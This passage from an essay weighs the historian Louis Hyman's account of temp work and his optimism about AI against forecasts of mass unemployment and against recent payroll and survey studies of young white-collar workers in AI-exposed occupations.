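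The official figures also miss subcontracting to firms like Versatronex, because they generally count contract workers only if they work at the client's premises. Someone who assembled Digital Microwave's boards in Versatronex's own factory would count as having a traditional job. Companies could therefore move a lot of work to cheaper and weaker employers without changing the share of alternative arrangements. Hyman's history of subcontracting supports his argument better than the statistic he chose.

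### Computers and routine work

The main rival explanation is that computers replaced people in routine tasks, such as bookkeeping, filing and repetitive machine work, because computers are good at following explicit rules. As computing became cheaper, firms used it for these tasks and hired more analysts and managers, whom computers made more productive. Cleaning, caring and serving food were hard to reduce to rules, so those jobs remained, often at low pay.

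The economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane tested this in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), using data from 1960 to 1998 on the tasks in each occupation. They found that work shifted away from routine tasks most in the industries that adopted computers fastest. By their estimate, the shift could explain 60 percent of the growth in relative demand for college graduates between 1970 and 1998. In a 2013 paper, Autor and David Dorn similarly found that local areas of the United States that had specialised in routine work adopted more computers, and more of their less-educated workers moved into service jobs.

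Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found in 2014 that middle-paid jobs had also fallen as a share of employment across 16 Western European countries. These countries have very different labour laws, so the similar results suggest that technology had a large effect on which jobs survived.

But this evidence is mostly about the work people do and what it pays, not whether they have a permanent contract. Apple hired a contractor to clean its offices, which no computer could do. Arindrajit Dube and Ethan Kaplan found in 2010 that outsourced janitors in the United States earned 4 to 7 percent less than comparable in-house janitors, and outsourced security guards 8 to 24 percent less. The work and the tools were much the same, so the difference is more likely to come from how companies organised the jobs than from technology.

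The evidence from timing is mixed. Consultants were promoting lean staffing in the 1970s, before most offices had desktop computers, which supports Hyman's argument. But large companies already had mainframes, and routine office work began to decline in the same decade.

The two explanations also overlap. Many of Manpower's early temps were typists, and computers later took over much of the typing. Once a company has divided a job into simple tasks, it can give them to a temp or, later, to a machine. Computers probably explain most of the decline in routine jobs, while employers' choices and the law better explain why many of the remaining jobs came with less protection.

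### Reviewers and the missing unions

Reviewers liked Hyman's history more than his remedies. Truthdig's *The Permanent Temp Economy* calls him a "thorough and fair-minded guide", and The Nation finds the book persuasive and richly detailed. But The Nation's reviewer thinks his evidence supports a different conclusion. If executives and consultants could undo the secure job, workers could fight to restore it, and Hyman gives established unions little part in that fight. Jacobin similarly objects that Hyman credits the strikes and factory occupations of the 1930s with winning New Deal protections but does not explain who would now force companies to accept the benefits he proposes. Giving up the fight over who counts as an employee could also help companies that want to avoid having employees.

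Events in Silicon Valley partly support the reviewers. After a year-long campaign that included a hunger strike and a boycott of Apple, the janitors won a union contract in 1992. Hewlett-Packard's janitors followed, and more than 1,500 people joined the union. The assembly workers used similar tactics and failed. Apple needed its Cupertino offices cleaned, but electronics companies could have their products made in Texas or China. Between 1983 and 1993, employment in the valley's electronics plants fell from 102,200 to 73,700.

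## How does his view of AI differ from forecasts of mass unemployment?

Hyman expects AI to improve most office jobs, while in the best-known forecasts, employers will need far fewer people. Mass unemployment has not appeared so far, which fits his view. But young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI are doing worse than he led readers to expect in 2023.

### From boring work to threatened graduates

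In his April 2023 essay, Hyman argued that ChatGPT would remove the tedious parts of office jobs without eliminating the jobs themselves. He mocked its prose but admired its ability to write code, because office workers who had never learned to program could now automate their own routine tasks, which he called everyday automation. A clerk at a medical supply company, for instance, could let ChatGPT track orders and deliveries in a spreadsheet and spend the time saved working out why a batch of medicine had gone missing.

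Hyman thought the obstacle to rapid change was organisational. Most people work for the kind of company that tried to go paperless and never quite managed it, and he warned that real change might take "a generation or two". He accepted that some "shortsighted corporations" would do the same work with fewer people, but he suspected that most successful ones would give their staff harder problems to solve.

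This prediction is surprising because Hyman's own book *Temp* describes investors rewarding executives for building lean corporations. He gives no reason why the same executives would now keep workers they don't need. He also writes that work a machine cannot do will "almost by definition" pay better, but cleaning and care work were hard to automate for decades and stayed badly paid.

His main evidence was an experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The working paper he cited had 444 participants, and the version published in *Science* later in 2023 had 453, all college-educated professionals. Each did two short writing tasks typical of their occupation, and a random half could use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced professionals graded the results. On average, ChatGPT cut the time by 40 percent and raised the quality by 18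 percent, and the weaker writers gained most.

These results fit Hyman's argument, but the working paper also reported that ChatGPT mostly replaced people's effort and did little to complement their skills. About two-thirds of its users said they had submitted its first draft unedited. If a task takes 40 percent less time, ten writers can produce two-thirds more, or six writers can produce as much as ten did before. The experiment cannot show which an employer would choose.

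By early 2026 Hyman sounded less sure. In Futurity's *What can history tell us about AI?* (2026), which combines interviews with him and the historian Angus Burgin, he still said the technology "won't determine the outcome". But he also said that AI threatens college graduates in a way no earlier wave of technology did, and that nobody yet knows whether new jobs will follow.

He was more confident again in *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!* (Hyman, 2026), an essay published on 29 April and based on a debate the previous autumn with Rama Chellappa, a Johns Hopkins AI researcher who was "far more pessimistic". Hyman describes a job as a bundle of tasks. The mechanical thresher took over one of a farmer's tasks, but farmers had many others, and those who left the land found work on the railroads that carried the larger harvests. He writes that "coders will lose their jobs, to be sure",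 but that everyone else will have a better bundle of tasks.

He also expects AI to spread wealth. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its maker, and he considers the best ones nearly as good as commercial models. Computing is also getting cheaper. If its price halves every two years, computing power that now requires a $10,000 chip will cost about $300 in ten years. He concludes that people will need only a laptop to make products for a world market, which makes AI "a great equalizer".

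Hyman's view of AI comes close to an optimistic technological determinism. In his account, AI brings equality because it is cheap and widely available, and he hardly mentions managers, unions or law. But a cheap tool does not guarantee its owner a good income. Handlooms were cheap, and so many people took up weaving that weavers' pay fell.

The essay also explains inequality differently from *Temp*. Hyman now says inequality has worsened since about 1970 because people used computers as "glorified typewriters", so productivity did not rise. That might explain why there was less new wealth to share, but *Temp*'s account of the reorganised corporation better explains why the rich got more of it.

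### What Amodei and Ford predict

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. According to The Washington Times (2026), he thought unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent. He compared AI to a train that nobody could stop but people could still steer, so he was not a strong determinist about the outcome.

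Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and argued that the past was a poor guide because AI is improving faster than people can retrain. He added that AI covers such a wide range of mental work that people who lose one office job may find it already doing the jobs they would have moved to. Displaced farmers could take railroad jobs because the machines that replaced them could only do farm work.

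The Washington Times replies that such predictions "are refuted by history," but Amodei predicts a break with history, so the lack of a precedent cannot refute him. The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) more carefully calls mass unemployment from AI unprecedented. The lack of a precedent is a reason to demand strong evidence for the forecast. In his remark about graduates, Hyman concedes that this wave is different in at least one way.

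Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, goes further than Amodei. In *AI Is Coming for All of Our Jobs*, published by *In These Times* in August 2026, he argues that AI companies need to replace workers to justify what they have spent. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent an estimated $410 billion in 2025. American workers earn about $18 trillion a year. A start-up called Mechanize openly aims to automate all human labour. Ford concludes that these technologies are "destined to displace human labor".

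His conclusion is deterministic, but much of his evidence is about investors and managers. He cites a Wall Street Journal report that executives had spent months saying privately that they could run their businesses with a fraction of their staff. Hyman could use the same evidence to show that people are making the decision to cut jobs. Staff could still lose their jobs, because executives under that much financial pressure may all decide the same way.

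Ford's figures are also weaker evidence than he suggests. The $410 billion is about 2.3 percent of the American wage bill. AI companies could earn that much by replacing a small share of workers, or by selling tools to people who keep their jobs.

### Enough work and good work

Amodei and Ford mainly predict how many jobs there will be, while Hyman's history is mostly about how good jobs are. The Silicon Valley women who assembled circuit boards at home had plenty of work, but it paid poorly and harmed them. Even if Hyman is right about that history, we can't infer much from it about whether employers will need as many people in 2030.

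Hyman answers forecasts of mass unemployment with the idea that work is unlimited. "On a farm, there is always more work to do," he writes in the April essay. The belief that there is a fixed amount of work to share out is called the lump of labour fallacy. He is right to reject it, but there can be endless work without anyone offering a living wage to do it.

Suppose an AI system can produce a report for $10 that takes a person four hours. An employer who would be equally happy with either has no reason to pay the person more than $2.50 an hour. Economists often answer that people would still find jobs, because computing power is limited and businesses would save it for its most valuable uses. That may keep people employed, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they can live on. Hyman expects computing to become cheaper, which could push that wage even lower.

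The handloom weavers are again the best historical example of a disaster that job counts alone would largely have missed. The IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) notes that many survived on collapsing wages and 18-hour workdays. In The Wire's *What happens to the weavers?*, the economist Anton Korinek warns that AI could likewise make human work less valuable even where people keep their jobs.

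Whether automation creates jobs also depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that a technology can reduce the labour needed for each product and still increase employment. If each product takes half as much labour and customers buy three times as many, employment rises by half. If they buy only 50 percent more, employment falls by a quarter.

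Hyman's best example, the assembly line, depended on growth in demand. By his figures, the time to assemble a car fell from 12.5 hours to about 30 minutes, so Ford had to sell 25 times as many cars to keep the same number of assemblers busy. Few families owned a car at the time, so demand could grow enormously. Companies' demand for expense reports seems less likely to grow that much.

### Everyday automation after AI agents

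In 2023 workers were in charge of everyday automation. A clerk chose a dull task, broke it into steps, asked ChatGPT for code and checked that it worked. An AI agent can take on the whole task, including working out the steps, and return a result. In February 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote that he was "no longer needed for the actual technical work of my job," in a post that Futurity reports had 86 million views.

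Agents also make it harder to separate the clerk's boring work from the interesting work that Hyman thought would remain. An agent with access to the company's orders, emails and delivery records could search for the missing medicine itself. The clerk might still need to telephone a warehouse or decide what to tell a hospital, but one clerk could do that for as many cases as several clerks handled before.

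Hyman argued in April 2026 that a tool is useless without a person, because AI can code "only what I imagine it to code". This is true of many jobs, and Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* similarly suggests that AI may take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. But the need for a person doesn't determine how many people a company needs. If one employee can direct ten agents, that employee may have a wonderful job while the company stops hiring others.

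Everyday automation probably still describes many offices, because people adopt new tools slowly. *The Agents Are Waking Up*, an essay in the newsletter *Generative History*, says most people its author knows still judge AI by versions far less capable than the best ones. Hyman has also applied his point about organisation to his own profession. He was the contact for a conference on using AI in historical research, which Johns Hopkins hosted in October 2026. The American Historical Association's *AI and History Conference 2026* (2026) lists among its main questions what "structural, methodological, and professional changes" historians need to make.

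### What the job figures show

The most detailed American evidence comes from a Stanford study of payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for millions of workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) compare occupations by their exposure to AI, meaning how much of their work it can do. The August 2026 version, with data to June, finds no sign that AI has displaced workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations is 19 percent below where it would be if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. The researchers find nothing similar among older, more experienced staff.

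The 19 percent is measured relative to the less exposed group. If employment in that group had grown by 10 percent, for example, it would have fallen by about 11 percent in the exposed group. Leng Mou (2026) reports in *Young People's Predicament Is More Than a Harder Job Search*, a Chinese article on the study, that the gap was about 15 percent in July 2025.

Some details suggest that AI is a cause. The declines are largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where they mainly use it to help them work. The gap also remains when the researchers exclude technology firms and computer occupations, which fits poorly with Hyman's prediction that coders would lose their jobs while everyone else gained. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and some of the trends began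 before generative AI. The researchers call their findings descriptive and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

When a company cuts hiring across all jobs, AI could be wrongly blamed for the decline. The November 2025 version of the paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for changes that affected a whole firm and still found a 16 percent relative decline. Leng Mou reports that in the newer version, such adjustments make the results more sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

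Even a perfect statistical adjustment would not separate the effects of the technology from those of managers' decisions. The gap between young and experienced workers comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people while experienced staff keep their jobs. AI may have made that possible, but firms did not have to do it. Managers can choose other responses to a change in business conditions, as Hewlett-Packard did in 1970 when orders fell and it shortened everyone's hours. A manager may also stop hiring beginners because AI already does their work or because she expects it to do so soon, and payroll data cannot distinguish between these reasons.

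A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US also found slower hiring. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while other employment has grown by 4.4 million. The gap comes from people employers never hired, and the report names AI as a possible cause.

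This is weaker evidence about AI than the Stanford study. The size of the gap depends on whether the old trend would have continued, and April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom more likely explain the early part of the fall. As with the payroll data, we cannot tell from the figures why an employer left a job unfilled.

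Other researchers find little effect on unemployment. In *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Atkinson and Yamco (2026) find a link between AI exposure and falling employment only among younger workers, and the decline is too small to affect the overall unemployment rate much. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) use a national household survey and find that unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly in the summer of 2026 compared with previous summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly that summer either.

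A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café is not unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, comes closer to measuring this kind of underemployment. Among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because graduates moved into lower-paying sectors. The Stanford researchers found little change in base pay, but a graduate who never enters a well-paid occupation does not lower the pay of those who do. For these graduates, the quality of the available jobs may be as serious a problem as the number.

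Norway is a useful comparison for Hyman's argument because its employers can use the same AI under different labour laws and with much stronger unions. Hernaes and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, examined all private-sector employment there up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by almost the same amount in the occupations most exposed to AI (0.1 percent) and least exposed (0.3 percent). This is encouraging for Hyman, but Norwegian firms may also use AI less or in different ways. A good test would compare firms that use the same tools equally but treat their staff differently.

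### Others who stress choice

The historian Jason Resnikoff shares Hyman's dislike of determinism but takes a much darker view of automation. In *Labor's End*, he argues that talk of automation helped employers make people work harder, weakened workers' power, and made the change seem inevitable. He tells Checa in *Workers must challenge the narrative of tech progress* that workers should not accept AI in the workplace as natural. Merchant (2026) takes a similar view of the present in *The real AI jobs apocalypse*, arguing that AI has not replaced tens of millions of workers but is making many of them miserable.

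In his writing on AI, Hyman assumes that a worker who automates a boring task gets something better to do. An employer could just as easily raise the worker's quota, or leave the worker to check a machine's output all day. As a historian of temp work, Hyman would recognise this possibility, but he gives it little attention when he writes about AI.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, emphasises workers' bargaining power. Its *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* blames slow wage growth on deliberate policies that favoured employers, and says technology had little to do with it. The institute is probably too dismissive of technology, given how closely the decline of routine jobs followed the spread of computers. But it explains more clearly than Hyman who would make employers share the gains. Hyman expects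 successful companies to see the benefit of sharing them, while the institute wants workers to have enough bargaining power to insist on a share.

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that people also choose which machines to develop. With David Autor, they have called for "pro-worker" AI that makes human expertise more valuable. Similarly, Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, find an "implicit technological determinism" in Silicon Valley's belief that AI naturally leads to automation, and they want more research on systems that help people work together. Hyman says little about how to design AI, but he cares whether anyone can run a model without paying a large company.

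Tadepalli thinks this programme is a mistake, because the same AI system can increase employment in one industry and reduce it in another, depending on demand. This is a fair objection to labelling a tool "pro-worker" once and for all, but it does not show that design is irrelevant. A system that drafts a diagnosis for a nurse to check creates different work from one that sends it straight to the patient. Tadepalli also rejects technological determinism while still expecting the worst. He agrees with Hyman that AI's effect on workers depends on the economy around it, but he regards hopes for pro-worker AI as a way of avoiding "the prospect of human irrelevance".
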